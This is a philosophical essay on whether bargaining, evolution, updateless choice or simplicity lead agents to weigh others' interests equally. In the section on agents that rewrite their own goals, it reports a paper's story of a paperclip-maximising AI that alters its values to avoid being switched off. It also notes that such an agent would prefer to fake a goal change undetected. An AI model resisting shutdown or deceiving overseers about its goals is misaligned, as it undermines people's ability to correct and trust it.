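Agents with many possible arrangements have to settle on one, and they often do so by bargaining. Suppose two agents can divide 10 units between them if they agree on how. Nash's method, which multiplies people's utilities, is also a standard theory of what rational bargainers will do. It measures each agent's gain from a fallback, which is what that agent gets if the talks fail. If the fallbacks are *a* and *b*, the first agent's share *x* is the number that maximises

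(*x* − *a*)(10 − *x* − *b*).

If both fallbacks are 0, this is *x*(10 − *x*), which is largest when each agent gets 5. If the first agent can get 6 units without a deal, the product becomes (*x* − 6)(10 − *x*), which is largest when the first agent gets 8 and the second gets 2. In both cases each agent receives its fallback plus half of whatever remains.

The agents' needs and merits are the same in both cases, and neither agent claims to be more important. The shares differ only because one agent can now do well alone. Bargaining of this kind produces equal shares when the agents have equal power.

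The philosopher David Gauthier tried to build a whole morality on such bargains in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He argued that agents who want only to satisfy their own preferences would do best as "constrained maximisers". Such agents keep to the terms rational bargainers would accept, provided others do too, even when they could gain by cheating. People can partly see each other's characters, so they tend to recognise cheats and exclude them from joint projects. Gauthier used a slightly different bargaining rule from Nash's, but it also gives 8 and 2 in the example.

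He did limit how people could use their power. Roughly, an agent may not improve his own position by making others worse off than they would have been in his absence. The first agent's 6 units count towards his fallback if he grew them, but not if he stole them from the second agent. The rule is attractive, but it is hard to see why a selfish thief should accept it before there is any agreement to keep. It also does nothing for people who have little to offer.

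Gauthier's agents must also keep agreements they never made. A selfish man may have good reason to keep a real promise, because breaking it would cost him partners. But he would also have agreed to wash his neighbour's car for £1,000, and since nobody offered him the money, he has no reason to wash it. Gauthier needs to explain why the bargain he imagines is different. (Some decision theorists think certain hypothetical agreements do bind rational agents, even agents who never interact.)

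Even if these problems can be solved, an agent still has only an indirect reason not to rob a stranger. On this view, robbery is a mistake because the robber loses other people's cooperation, and the stranger's suffering matters only because it affects how people respond. Most people who believe in equality think the suffering is itself a reason not to rob the stranger.

### Binmore's meeting place

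Binmore also starts with self-interested people, but he thinks evolution gave them a sense of fairness that saves them from haggling. The folk theorem implies that they have far too many stable arrangements to choose from. According to Ślepowroński, Binmore thinks they choose by implicitly working out what they would agree to if someone were going to reassign their identities at random afterwards. This resembles Rawls's original position, but Binmore offers it as a description of how people actually solve everyday problems.

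Binmore suggests that it began with food. Any hunter might come home with nothing, so it made sense for relatives to insure each other by sharing. To see the point of this, a hunter only had to imagine his own future with and without meat. Later, people learned to imagine being somebody else. They came to treat some strangers as they treated their relatives, at first by mistake, and kept doing so because it worked. As evidence, he cites foragers in Greenland, the Kalahari and the Amazon, who all share food although they live far apart in very different environments.

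Bargaining without knowing who one is requires extended preferences, which Binmore calls empathetic preferences, and a scale for comparing one person's gains with another's. He doesn't think there is a correct scale, but he thinks people from similar backgrounds compare gains in similar ways because the same social evolution has shaped them.

In one of his examples, Adam and Eve are choosing where to meet. If they fail to meet, Adam gets 4 and Eve gets 2. These are three of their ten options:

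| Place | Adam gets | Eve gets | Total | Adam's gain × Eve's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 28 | 26 | 54 | 24 × 24 = 576 |
| 7 | 34 | 22 | 56 | 30 × 20 = 600 |
| 8 | 40 | 18 | 58 | 36 × 16 = 576 |

Place 6 gives Adam and Eve equal gains, place 8 gives the largest total, and Nash's method selects place 7. A rule of equal gains therefore selects place 6 if a unit for Eve counts the same as a unit for Adam. But if their culture has taught them both to count each unit of Eve's as 2.25 of Adam's, her gain of 16 at place 8 counts as 36, which equals Adam's. The same rule then selects place 8, where Eve gets 18 instead of 26.

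This is a serious problem because, in Binmore's theory, the balance of power in a society influences the scale. If women have long had to make do with less, people may come to believe that women benefit a lot from a little, and a division that looks equal will then give them little. Ślepowroński cites the economist Mozaffar Qizilbash, who objects that this brings back the differences in status that Rawls meant the original position to exclude.

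Binmore would also like people to use the original position to plan large social reforms, though he holds that normative judgements only express preferences. Ślepowroński replies that Binmore repeatedly warns against applying the habits of small groups to whole societies. Compulsory sharing may suit foragers whose food lasts a few days, but it could be very inefficient for people who store grain and plan years ahead. Even if Binmore is right about how fairness evolved, people would still have to decide how far to extend it.

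### Can fair-minded agents outcompete selfish ones?

In Binmore's account, people use fairness to get what they want. To study whether selection could produce agents who care about fairness itself, economists use the indirect evolutionary approach, which Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari introduced in 1992. Agents in these models act on their preferences, but how many descendants or imitators they have depends on their material payoffs, such as food or money. A preference for something other than food, such as fairness, can therefore spread if it brings the agents who have it more food.

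In *Egalitarianism and Evolution*, Torsell uses this approach to study a bargaining game. Two agents each demand 2.5, 5 or 7.5 units out of 10, without knowing the other's demand. If the demands total 10 or less, each agent gets what it demanded. Otherwise, both get nothing. Each agent plays 50 rounds with one randomly chosen partner. It starts with random expectations, updates them by counting the partner's past demands, and makes whatever demand looks best at the time.

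Selfish agents care only about their own units. Fair-minded agents also dislike inequality, and in the main version their utility is

own units − 0.25 × the difference between the two agents' units.

Torsell simulated 100,000 pairings of each kind and found these average totals over 50 rounds:

| | With a selfish partner | With a fair-minded partner |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish agent | 228 | 223 |
| Fair-minded agent | 236 | 234 |

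Fair-minded agents do better than selfish ones with either kind of partner. If types that earn more also multiply faster, fair-minded agents will eventually take over a very large population, however few there are at the start. Torsell also simulated 1,000 populations of 200 agents, and the fair-minded type took over in 990 of them. The selfish type won only where it started with a very large majority.

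The fair-minded agents do better partly because they are slower to give in. Suppose an agent is sure that its partner will demand either 5 or 7.5. A selfish agent will settle for 2.5 if it thinks the chance of the larger demand is above 50%. A fair-minded agent dislikes getting less than its partner, so it holds out for 5 until that chance is above about 71%. This makes its partner more likely to learn to demand less. Fair-minded pairs also reach a stable agreement after about three rounds on average, compared with about six for selfish pairs, so they lose less to incompatible demands.

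This is the best support here for the idea that selection can produce agents who value fairness for its own sake, though Torsell says it shows only that this is possible. The populations contain only two types, and they play one kind of game, in which both agents get zero if they don't reach an agreement. An aversion to inequality might be a disadvantage in other games. When the possible demands are 4, 5 and 6, its advantage almost disappears, and the average totals are all 222 or 223.

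The preference that spreads also doesn't give both agents equal weight, although it is egalitarian about distribution. When a fair-minded agent has more than its partner, its utility is 0.75 times its own units plus 0.25 times its partner's. When it has less, its utility is 1.25 times its own units *minus* 0.25 times its partner's, so its utility rises if the partner loses some.

### Altruism, spite and a little Kant

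Other preferences do better in models of other games. *Evolutionarily stable preferences* (Alger, 2023) reviews this work and gives an example about two people fishing in the same lake. The more one of them fishes, the less the other gains from each extra hour. If both care only about their own catch, each puts in 4 units of effort and gets a payoff of 16. If one of them is instead spiteful, and values the other's losses half as much as their own gains, the spiteful person fishes more, and the other expects this and fishes less. The spiteful person's payoff rises slightly above 16, while the other's falls to about 15. Spite can therefore spread, although two spiteful people at the same lake get only about 14.8 each.

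When people work better together, the same reasoning favours altruism, because a partner who can see that you care about the team will put in more effort. In the family of games Alger uses, a number *c* between −1 and 1 measures how much one person's effort adds to the value of the other's. If each agent gives its own payoff a weight of 1, the stable weight for the other's payoff is

*c* / (2 − *c*).

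At the lake *c* is −0.5, so the stable weight is −0.2. If *c* is 0.2, the stable weight is one ninth, which is the ratio of 0.1 to 0.9 that the coin gave our agent. The stable weight gets close to 1, which would mean counting both people equally, only as *c* approaches its upper limit. These games can favour concern for others, but rarely equal concern.

All this depends on people being able to see each other's preferences. Alger reports that if preferences are hidden and people meet at random, selection favours those who maximise their own payoff.

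Hidden preferences can still become more moral if similar people tend to meet. Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, found that selection then favours a mixture of self-interest and something like Immanuel Kant's test of asking what would happen if everyone acted as you do. Such a person maximises

(1 − *k*) × my payoff, given what the other person does
+ *k* × my payoff if the other person did the same as me.

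In the prisoner's dilemma above, someone with a *k* of 0.6 who faces a cooperator will cooperate, because cooperating scores 3 and defecting scores 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.6. They would also cooperate with a defector, since cooperating then scores 1.8 and defecting scores 1. Someone with a *k* of 0.2 would defect against a cooperator, because defecting scores 4.2 and cooperating still scores 3.

The stable value of *k* is the chance that someone with a rare new preference will meet another person who has it. It is high among close relatives, who often inherit the same preferences, and zero when people meet at random. The exact result is disputed. *Homo Moralis and Regular Altruists* gives a counterexample and a repair, but also argues that the result fails if people may randomise between actions, in which case any stable preference would lead people to behave like ordinary altruists.

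Both parts of the formula concern the person's own payoff. Someone with a *k* of 1 asks what would happen to them if everyone acted the same way, and doesn't need to consider what the other person wants. This works well when both people are in the same position, as they are in these games. It is less helpful when the positions differ, such as when a person decides how to treat a chicken.

### The cost of being fair, and of being seen to be

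Spite works at the lake because the other person gives way. DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton point out in *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* that earlier models ruled out people who refuse to give way. Spite gains nothing against an agent that can commit to 4 units of effort whatever its neighbour does. Once such fixed habits are possible, altruism and spite are no longer the only stable outcomes. If thinking carries even a tiny penalty, the winner in a single game is the simple habit of playing as two selfish agents would.

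But animals face many situations, and learning a separate habit for each takes a lot of effort. DiGiovanni and colleagues simulated agents that played two different games and were penalized for each habit they had. When the penalty was high enough, the population usually settled on one attitude towards others and applied it in both games. This might explain why people care about others instead of calculating what would benefit themselves each time.

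Their general attitude could again be altruism or spite. When half the games rewarded helping and half rewarded harming to the same degree, the agents became somewhat altruistic. When one game strongly rewarded harming and the other only weakly rewarded helping, spite evolved once the harmful game made up about a tenth of the total. When nine games in ten rewarded harming, the attitude that evolved left the population with almost the lowest total payoff in the simulations.

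Showing that one is cooperative can also involve a loss. Ao and Wu (2026) study a population of selfish people and "conditional cooperators", who get extra satisfaction from mutual cooperation, in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*. With the payoffs used above and a bonus of 3 for mutual cooperation, conditional cooperators will cooperate if they think there is at least a 50% chance that the other person will. Nobody can tell which type the other person is, so if slightly fewer than half the people are conditional cooperators, everyone defects and gets 1.

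Ao and Wu then let people act through a "moral AI", a program that visibly cannot defect. Conditional cooperators who see that a partner uses one can safely cooperate, so cooperation appears where there was none. But selfish people can see it too, and they exploit those who have given up the option of defecting. Selfish people therefore earn more and become more common, so the technology ends up reducing the number of conditional cooperators until too few remain to keep it in use.

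Ao and Wu find that if people can refuse to deal with anyone who hasn't made the same commitment, there is an equilibrium in which both types commit and earn the same, so selfishness no longer spreads. This supports Gauthier's emphasis on excluding cheats, but refusal doesn't guarantee that outcome, because selfish people still do better in other equilibria.

### Agents that rewrite their own goals

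Evolution changes preferences over generations, but an agent that could edit its own goals might change them within hours. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) begins with a story about a paperclip maximiser whose programmers are thinking of switching it off. It could promise to look after them, but they know it would break the promise once it was strong enough. So it rewrites its goals to give half the weight to paperclips and half to what the programmers want, because it expects to make more paperclips if it stays switched on. Later, to reassure everyone else, it gives a third each to paperclips, the programmers and humanity.

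Miller and colleagues think that an agent will usually make such a change only under three conditions:

1. It expects the change to turn out better by the standards of its old goals.
2. It cares how other agents will treat it.
3. Those agents can at least partly see what its goals are.

Suppose the stranger will only work with agents who give strangers a weight of at least 0.3. If the partnership is valuable enough, our agent should change its weights from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.7 and 0.3. It has no reason to raise the stranger's weight further to 0.5, and it would rather pretend to change if it could do so undetected.

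Miller and colleagues use this to challenge a version of the orthogonality thesis said to hold in *any* environment. A more intelligent agent will understand game theory better, so its intelligence may affect which goals it ends up with. This is close to Newsome's suggestion that minds become more alike as they become more intelligent.

But they need not become more egalitarian. In another of their examples, two agents must agree on how to split $100, or both get nothing. An agent that rewrites its goals so that it would hate to receive less than $80 will probably get $80. If both agents do this, neither gets anything. And if many agents compete so fiercely that even a slight disadvantage is fatal, they may all converge on nearly the same goals, but these would be whichever goals best help them survive.

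### When the other side has no power

The agent in these arguments has a reason to be fair only if fairness gets it something it already wants. This reason can be excellent, but it doesn't depend on where the agent's preferences came from. The agent would gain just as much from cooperating with the stranger if a wise designer had chosen its weight of 0.9 after long thought.

Learning that selection favours fairness doesn't obviously give people a reason to be egalitarian either. A woman who finds out that she dislikes inequality because her ancestors got more food by refusing to accept less than half hasn't learned that inequality is bad. If evolutionary explanations discredit partiality, this one should make her suspicious of her dislike of inequality too.

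The most serious objection is that fairness stops being useful when the other side has nothing to offer. In the division of 10 units, as the first agent's fallback rises from 6 to 8 to 10, the second agent's share falls from 2 to 1 to 0. Repeated play doesn't help someone who can't retaliate, and Gauthier's bargainers have no reason to include someone who can't contribute. Miller and colleagues likewise say that an agent far more powerful than everyone else would have no need to change its goals. On these terms, chickens would get nothing, and so would a person who was too ill to work and whom nobody else cared about.

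A defender can reply that people often go on valuing something after it stops being useful, as the woman who took up cycling for her asthma did. If dealing with equals has taught someone to care about fairness, they may also be fair to those who can't repay them. This is plausible, but it depends on how much they care. Suppose one of Torsell's fair-minded agents could simply take all 10 units. In the main version, taking everything gives it a utility of 7.5 (10 − 0.25 × 10) and an equal split gives it 5, so it takes everything. If it disliked inequality three times as much, taking everything would give it a utility of only 2.5, and it would choose the equal split.

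Torsell found that agents with this stronger dislike also did better than selfish ones. Bargaining among equals could therefore produce agents who would share with the powerless. But if they often met powerless agents, they would repeatedly give away units that a selfish agent would keep, and selection might then disfavor them.

An individual agent could still hold on to its values. In the story by Miller and colleagues, the paperclip maximiser eventually becomes powerful enough to turn everyone into paperclips, but it doesn't, because its goals have really changed. It even searches itself for anything its earlier self might have hidden to change it back.

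## Does choosing as if one did not know one's own values lead to impartiality?

The paperclip maximiser that rewrote its goals did so while it still had something to gain. An agent may similarly want to commit itself before it learns which position it will occupy. The discussion of Wei Dai's *Where do selfish values come from?* contains a simple example of this.

An egoist is about to be copied. Afterwards, one copy will choose between taking 1 unit of pleasure for itself and giving 2 units to the other copy. Before the copying, the egoist regards both copies as its own future. If it thinks it is equally likely to wake up as either, it expects 0.5 units if the chooser takes the pleasure and 1 unit if the chooser gives the 2 units to the other copy, so it hopes the chooser will give. But after the copying, the chooser knows which copy it is. If it is still an egoist, it will take the 1 unit,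 because the other copy's pleasure is no longer its own. The original egoist would therefore like to stop being an egoist before it is copied.

Dai wonders what this sort of conflict implies about human selfishness. In one design he considers, a selfish agent starts out caring about everyone and, each time it observes something, stops caring about anyone who hasn't observed the same thing. A machine built this way would freeze its current values to prevent further changes. Dai thinks a person might instead decide the changes were a mistake and reverse them. Someone who restored the values they had before their first observation would no longer be selfish.

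Dai draws no firm conclusion from this. Rewinding leads to impartiality only because this design starts with concern for everybody. An agent that had cared from the start about whoever occupies its own body would still be selfish after rewinding. Dai doubts that people are born with a detailed enough description of themselves to start out that way. One reader replied that people don't need such a description, because an agent can point to itself, much as a number in a computer's memory can pick out a place in a file on the same computer.

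### Choosing a policy before learning the facts

An updateless agent chooses the policy that looked best before it learned its own position, and sticks to it afterwards. The policy can include different actions for different discoveries, so the agent still uses what it learns. Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017) gives the example of biting into an apple that tastes foul. Anyone planning ahead would decide to throw away an apple that tasted foul, so an updateless agent throws it away.

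Updateless choice makes a difference in a puzzle called counterfactual mugging. A being that can predict your choices perfectly tosses a coin. If it lands tails, the being asks you for $100. If it lands heads, the being gives you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid after tails. Before the toss, being someone who pays is worth

0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950.

Then the coin lands tails. Paying now gets you nothing, although people who are disposed to pay do much better on average.

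Oesterheld thinks you should pay, mainly because you would have wanted to commit to paying in advance. You could have done this without foreseeing this particular puzzle, by adopting a general rule of doing whatever you would have committed to before you learned the latest facts.

### Copies who buy coupons

Ignorance of one's position can make a selfish agent act like an altruist, but the result depends on exactly what the agent values. Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, shows this with a machine that tosses a fair coin. It creates one person after heads and two identical people in identical rooms after tails. Everyone it creates can buy a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. Nobody can tell whether there is a person next door, but if there is, both will make the same decision. Armstrong asks which policy they would want all of them to follow,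 rather than how likely they should think tails is.

Let the price be *x* pounds. If they want the largest *total* welfare, buying loses *x* once after heads and gains 1 − *x* twice after tails. It is therefore worth

½(−*x*) + ½ × 2(1 − *x*) = 1 − 1.5*x*,

and they should buy at any price below about 67p. If they want the highest *average* welfare, the gain after tails counts only once. Buying is then worth ½(−*x*) + ½(1 − *x*) = ½ − *x*, and they should buy only below 50p. At 60p, people who care about the total will buy and people who care about the average won't.

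The most a selfish person would pay could be either 67p or 50p, depending on what she counts as herself. Call the two possible people Beauty and Snow White, and suppose that after heads the machine is equally likely to create either one. If Beauty cares only about her own body, she doesn't mind a loss when only Snow White exists. Buying is then worth −¼*x* + ½(1 − *x*) = ½ − ¾*x* to her, so she would pay up to 67p, the same as people who care about everyone's total welfare. If she also identifies with Snow White when Snow White is the only one with her mind, she would pay up to 50p.

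This doesn't tell us how selfish people would share anything. As Armstrong notes, identical agents who follow the same policy can't expect to gain at each other's expense. Agents who differ may disagree about who should get most of the benefit from cooperating, and then they have to negotiate. Armstrong's theory can't handle such cases without an agreed way of dividing the benefit, and he leaves that problem aside.

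### Not knowing what one will value

Sleeping Beauty knows what she wants and is uncertain only about her situation. To argue from the contingency of preferences, we have to start earlier, before the agent knows its own values.

Suppose a coin toss decides whether 10 units of resources go to value A or value B, and each value's benefit is the square root of its share. If the winner takes everything, each value's expected benefit is ½ × √10, or about 1.58. If supporters of both values commit beforehand to equal shares, each value's benefit is √5, or about 2.24, however the coin lands. Supporters of either value should therefore prefer to share.

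They gain from sharing because of diminishing returns. If each value's benefit were simply the number of units it got, both policies would be worth 5, so neither would be better. If both values were projects that needed all 10 units to achieve anything, letting the winner take everything would be better.

The equal split also depends on both sides having the same chance of winning. If A had a 90% chance, it could expect 0.9 × √10, or about 2.85, without an agreement. That is more than the 2.24 it would get from an equal split, so its supporters should accept no less than 8.1 of the 10 units.

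We can do the same calculation for the agent whose weights came from a coin toss. Suppose it has to divide 10 units between itself and the stranger, and each person's welfare is the square root of their share. With weights of 0.9 for itself and 0.1 for the stranger, it keeps about 9.9 units. If the coin had landed tails, it would have given the stranger 9.9. These outcomes score about 2.86 and 0.63 by its actual weights, an average of 1.75, while an equal split scores 2.24. The average and the equal-split score are the same by the weights it would have had after tails. So committing to an equal split before the toss, if that were possible, would have given a higher average score by either set of weights.

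This is the first step in the argument that depends on the coin, because the agreement is attractive only to an agent that could have had other weights. But the agent never made the agreement, and it now scores 2.86 by keeping nearly everything.

### Agents who reason alike

Oesterheld offers a reason to share that doesn't require an actual agreement. He starts with a game described by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter in 1983. Twenty people who can't communicate each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Anyone who cooperates gives each of the others $2, and anyone who defects gets $5. Each player gets $5 if all defect and $38 if all cooperate. No player's choice affects the others', so a selfish player seems to do best by defecting. But if the players think alike, reasoning that leads one of them to cooperate will lead the others to cooperate too. Hofstadter called this superrationality.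 When he tried the game on 20 friends and colleagues, 14 defected and six cooperated.

Oesterheld applies the idea to agents who are too far apart to interact. A sufficiently large universe probably contains many agents who reason as we do but value different things. Suppose one of them cares only about reducing suffering, and can produce either 1 unit of what she values or 100 units of what others value. If she helps the others, her choice is evidence that agents who think like her are also helping values other than their own, including hers.

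In his simplest model, each agent can produce *b* units for its own values or *c* units for each of *k* agents chosen at random. If they all decide alike, they do better by helping whenever *kc* is greater than *b*. When *k* is 1, an agent should help another whenever the recipient gains more than the helper gives up, just as it should if it gave both agents' values equal weight.

Oesterheld thinks any remaining favouritism is wasteful. Suppose two such agents can each take 10 units or give the other 11. If each puts a weight of 0.9 on its own utility, both take the 10. If they use equal weights, both give and each gets 11. He concludes that the agents should all maximise the same impartially weighted sum of their utilities, though he admits he has no proof that biased weights always do worse.

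Impartial weights are not necessarily equal, however. If a millionaire and a beggar had different aims that counted equally, the millionaire would spend half her fortune on the beggar's aims and get little in return, so she would have no reason to join the compromise. Oesterheld prefers weights that make everyone gain equally from the compromise, and suggests that the gains should probably be proportional to the resources behind each set of values. That lets power affect the weights, as it does in ordinary bargaining.

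His story about a cake machine is close to the coin toss. Agent 1 likes strawberry cake twice as much as vanilla, and agent 2 likes vanilla twice as much as strawberry. Tomorrow they will each get control of part of a machine's output, but they don't know which flavour it makes. Each agent will be able to send itself some cake or send the other agent 20% more. If an agent gets 2 units of utility from a cake of its favourite flavour and 1 from the other, and can send itself one cake, the policies give each agent these amounts:

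| | Machine makes its favourite | Machine makes the other flavour | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each sends cake to itself | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Each sends cake to the other | 2.4 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| All cake goes to whoever likes it more | 4.4 | 0 | 2.2 |

Both agents should choose the last policy today. Tomorrow they learn that the machine makes vanilla. Agent 1 now gets nothing if it follows the policy, but could get a whole cake by pressing the other button. Oesterheld thinks agent 1 should still send the cake to agent 2, because both agents did better in expectation by committing to the policy.

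Even if all of this works, the agents don't come to value each other's aims for their own sake. They adopt a compromise because it serves the values they already have. Oesterheld compares them to an egoist in sixteenth-century Spain who behaves like a devout Catholic to avoid punishment. One advantage over ordinary bargaining is that they can have reason to help someone who could never help them in return, but only if that person reasons about cooperation as they do. This excludes young children and animals, whom Oesterheld cares about for reasons unrelated to superrationality.

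He also accepts that most agents may not reason in this way, but thinks this hardly matters if there are enough agents. If your cooperation makes each of a billion others 1% more likely to cooperate, you can expect ten million more of them to do so. He thinks superrationality has few implications for how people on Earth should treat one another, because there are far fewer of them than agents elsewhere and they can usually deal with each other directly. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview* lists work on Oesterheld's idea up to 2025, under the name "evidential cooperation in large worlds", but the institute doesn't currently prioritize research on it.

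### Trading places with a simulated civilisation

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has used similar reasoning to extend the golden rule to civilisations that could never meet. He wants to help people in abject poverty and animals in factory farms, largely because he would have wanted their help if their situations had been reversed. They have little to offer him, so he doesn't think the rule is only about getting favours back.

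In his example, a civilisation can try to build an AI that does what the civilisation wants, but has a 10% chance of going extinct in the attempt. It could instead simulate the evolution of another civilisation and give that one control of its own world. If every civilisation did this, each would lose its own world and gain someone else's, and nobody would have to take the 10% risk.

Selfish civilisations could take advantage of the others by accepting new worlds while keeping their own. To prevent this, the simulators would first test whether the simulated people would make the same offer to somebody else, and release only those who would. Christiano thinks this gives even people who reject updateless choice a reason to be generous, because they might be in a simulation, being tested.

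Christiano admits the plan is insane and would much rather build an AI that does what people want. The plan depends on how well the simulators can detect people who only pretend to be generous. It also doesn't give everyone's preferences equal weight, because civilisations that fail the test get nothing.

One reader worried that Christiano might be counting the golden rule twice. If he values aliens because of the rule and also follows a decision theory that recommends being nice to them, he could end up nicer than the original intuition supports. Christiano answered that if decision theory turned out to capture the intuition, the intuition would be weaker evidence about what he values. This is a problem for using updateless choice to support equal weight. The better updateless choice explains our feeling that we should treat others as we would like to be treated, the less that feeling shows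 that their preferences matter in themselves.

### Insurance that arrives too late

The agents in the cake story knew their tastes before they knew what the machine would make, so each could see that it would gain from a commitment. An agent doesn't usually get a similar opportunity with its most basic values, because it already has them when it starts making choices.

Armstrong (2017), in *Acausal trade*, considers someone who learns that they had an even chance of being born with radically different values, ones they consider stupid. If both possible people could have negotiated before either existed, they might have agreed to serve each other's values. But Armstrong argues that you have nothing to gain from such an agreement once you exist: "Never-existence insurance always arrives too late." He accepts that reasonable agents will prepare for puzzles like counterfactual mugging by committing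 early. But he sees no profit in paying if someone first thinks about the mugging after the coin has landed tails.

He allows some exceptions. You might be unsure whether you are a simulation that someone is running before the real you exists. Or there might be a large network of agents who have committed to the agreement and will enforce it. Worlds in which you had other values might also be real, and you might care what happens in them. You could then try to trade with their inhabitants by reasoning as they do, but this works only if you are similar enough to them. Another essay in Armstrong's series, also called *Acausal trade* (2017), raises the possibility that agents who are unusual enough and want sufficiently different things will not trade this way at all.

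Nobody actually made the agreement, just as nobody made Gauthier's imagined bargain. A post on the economics website Econlib (2014) denies that agreements people would have made behind a veil of ignorance have any moral force.

An agent can also decline to step behind the veil because the two positions were never symmetrical. The process that gave me my values may have been very unlikely to give me yours, at least if the result still had to be *me*. If so, I had little reason to insure against having them.

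Someone could reply that it is rational to be updateless even if one never had the chance to commit. Oesterheld mentions several attempts to show this, but he relies on the argument from commitment because he thinks it is more obvious and better established.

Armstrong's objection is weaker where people don't know what they will value. A woman of twenty-five may not know whether she will care most about her work, her religion or her grandchildren when she is seventy. She already exists, so she can still make a plan that leaves something for each. But that plan would share her resources among her own possible future selves, which doesn't give her a reason to share them with anybody else.

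### Choosing without any values

If the agent did step back to a point where it had no values, it would be indifferent between sharing the 10 units and burning them. Rawls and Harsanyi avoided this problem by assuming that the people behind their veils still want to do well.

A natural approach is for the agent to choose the policy that does best on average across all the values it might have had, but the result depends on which values it includes. Suppose it includes every possible value along with its exact opposite, and considers the two equally likely. The scores the coherent Caligula gives each policy then cancel out the benevolent person's, as do those of every other pair, so every policy averages zero.

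The agent could restrict itself to values that its genes, upbringing or training might easily have given it. This would let it choose, but those values will rarely be equally likely, so it has no obvious reason to weigh them equally. It might also keep some of its present values without noticing. A man who believes that servants should obey their masters could choose as if he might turn out to be a servant and still want servants to obey.

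### A bargain between possible values

Averaging over possible values can also be very unfair to some of them. Imagine that people build a machine to give them what they value, but start it off with a 50% probability that they value only rainbows and a 50% probability that they value only puppies. It will soon learn which is true. Filling the world with rainbows is worth 100 if they value rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies.

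If each value concerns only the world where people hold it, the machine should find out what they value and provide it. That scores ½ × 100 + ½ × 90 = 95, whereas always making rainbows scores 50. But people can also care about what happens, or would have happened, in other possible worlds. Suppose rainbow lovers care just as much about rainbows in the world where people value puppies, and puppy lovers care just as much about puppies in the world where people value rainbows. Always making rainbows now scores ½ × (100 + 100) = 100, while finding out what people value still scores 95. An updateless machine would go on making rainbows even after it learned that everyone wanted puppies.

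A recent proposal called Geometric UDT (updateless decision theory) treats the possible values as parties to a bargain. Each value's fallback is how well it would be satisfied if the machine learned what people value and acted on it. The machine uses Nash's method, choosing the policy that maximizes the product of the gains over these fallbacks, and no value can end up below its fallback. In this example, no policy improves on the fallback for both values, so the machine gives puppies to people who value them.

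The proposal also changes what the agent with the coin should do. Suppose it can have ten units of welfare for itself or give fifty to the stranger, and that each of its two possible sets of weights applies to both ways the coin could have landed. If it averages over the two sets, it should give the stranger the fifty even after heads. By the heads weights, this policy scores 5, while letting each possible agent act on its own weights scores 7 on average. So under Geometric UDT the agent keeps the ten after heads. If it instead divides ten units with diminishing returns, an equal split scores better by both sets of weights, and Geometric UDT recommends one. Geometric UDT therefore leads to equal treatment only where both possible agents would benefit.

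This method also fails when two values are exact opposites. Anything that benefits the benevolent person harms Caligula to the same degree, so no policy can benefit both. If both are on the list, the product of the gains can never rise above zero, and the method can't rank a policy that helps every other value above one that helps none.

One critic of Geometric UDT objected that if the machine's even odds accurately describe what people care about, it is right to make rainbows everywhere. A defender answered that people might be unsure which of two values they really hold, and would then want protection in case the machine ignored the true one. This makes sense for someone uncertain about their own values, but an agent can be certain of what it values and still know that a coin toss could have made it value something else.

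## Are impartial values simpler or more beautiful, and does that matter?

Bargains, including imaginary ones, give an agent something in return for treating others as equals. Newsome never explained his aesthetic reason for doing so, but it doesn't require the agent to get anything back, since an agent might come to find its own favouritism ugly.

An agent that dislikes unexplained exceptions in its theories may also dislike them in its values, and remove them. The rule "everyone counts, but I count nine times as much" seems to contain such an exception, much like a law of gravity that held everywhere except in one city. Physicists would look for some feature of the city that explained the difference, and would suspect a mistake if they found none. The rule is asymmetrical in the sense that its result changes if the agent and a stranger trade places, whereas the result of "everyone counts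 the same" stays the same.

This argument is better than it may look, because it relies on something the agent already wants and doesn't require that contingent preferences lose their support. The coin toss matters only because it rules out one explanation the agent might have given for the exception, that somebody had found it especially important.

The literary scholar Elaine Scarry, in *On Beauty and Being Just*, a set of lectures from 1998, goes further and argues that beautiful things lead people towards justice. She observes that symmetry is the feature people have most persistently found beautiful, and that Rawls described fairness as a "symmetry of everyone's relations to each other". Augustine thought that the soul looks for equality in colours, music, cakes and roses. When the philosopher Stuart Hampshire told Scarry that beauty and justice are connected only by analogy, she answered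 that the analogy matters most where justice is missing, because beautiful things still keep equality in view there. From her front door, for example, she can see the four matching petals of a poppy, but not drivers all over town obeying the same traffic rule.

*On Beauty and Being Fair* (2005), a blog post, complains that such claims sound like armchair psychology. Scarry does make them hard to test, since she won't say whether equality should take a year or a millennium to spread from the sky to society, and she grants that Augustine wasn't recommending the overthrow of any hierarchy. The post suggests she could instead say that justice is itself beautiful, so anyone who loves beauty in general will love justice. That would apply directly to our agent, but only if it prefers perfect symmetry. The Romantics, as Scarry notes, preferred symmetry with some departures from it, so they might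 have found a rule with one exception more beautiful than a rule with none.

### Counting the bits

Description length measures simplicity in a way that depends less on taste. It is the length of the shortest computer program that produces a thing, counted in bits, or yes-or-no choices. A million repetitions of "01" have a short description, because the program can be just "print 01 a million times". A record of a million coin tosses usually has no description much shorter than the record itself.

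*Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind* (Leuenberger 2017, first posted in 2014) uses this idea to address Sidgwick's conflict between egoism and universal benevolence. Leuenberger considers the objection that an agent's utility function could be inverted for everyone else, so that their misery counts as good. He answers that such a function would have to distinguish one agent from all the others. It would therefore contain information about that agent, so we should expect it to be more complex than a function that doesn't distinguish between agents. He chooses the simpler function by Occam's razor, the maxim that one should prefer the simpler hypothesis. His reply is brief and the paper is mostly about other things, but the same reasoning would count against any utility function that favours a particular agent.

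The extra information is small. Each yes-or-no answer can halve the number of candidates, so 33 answers can distinguish about 8.6 billion people. Those 33 bits take up about as much space as four characters of ordinary text. *Robust de-anonymization of large sparse datasets*, a paper on privacy, also notes that 33 bits are enough to pick out anyone alive.

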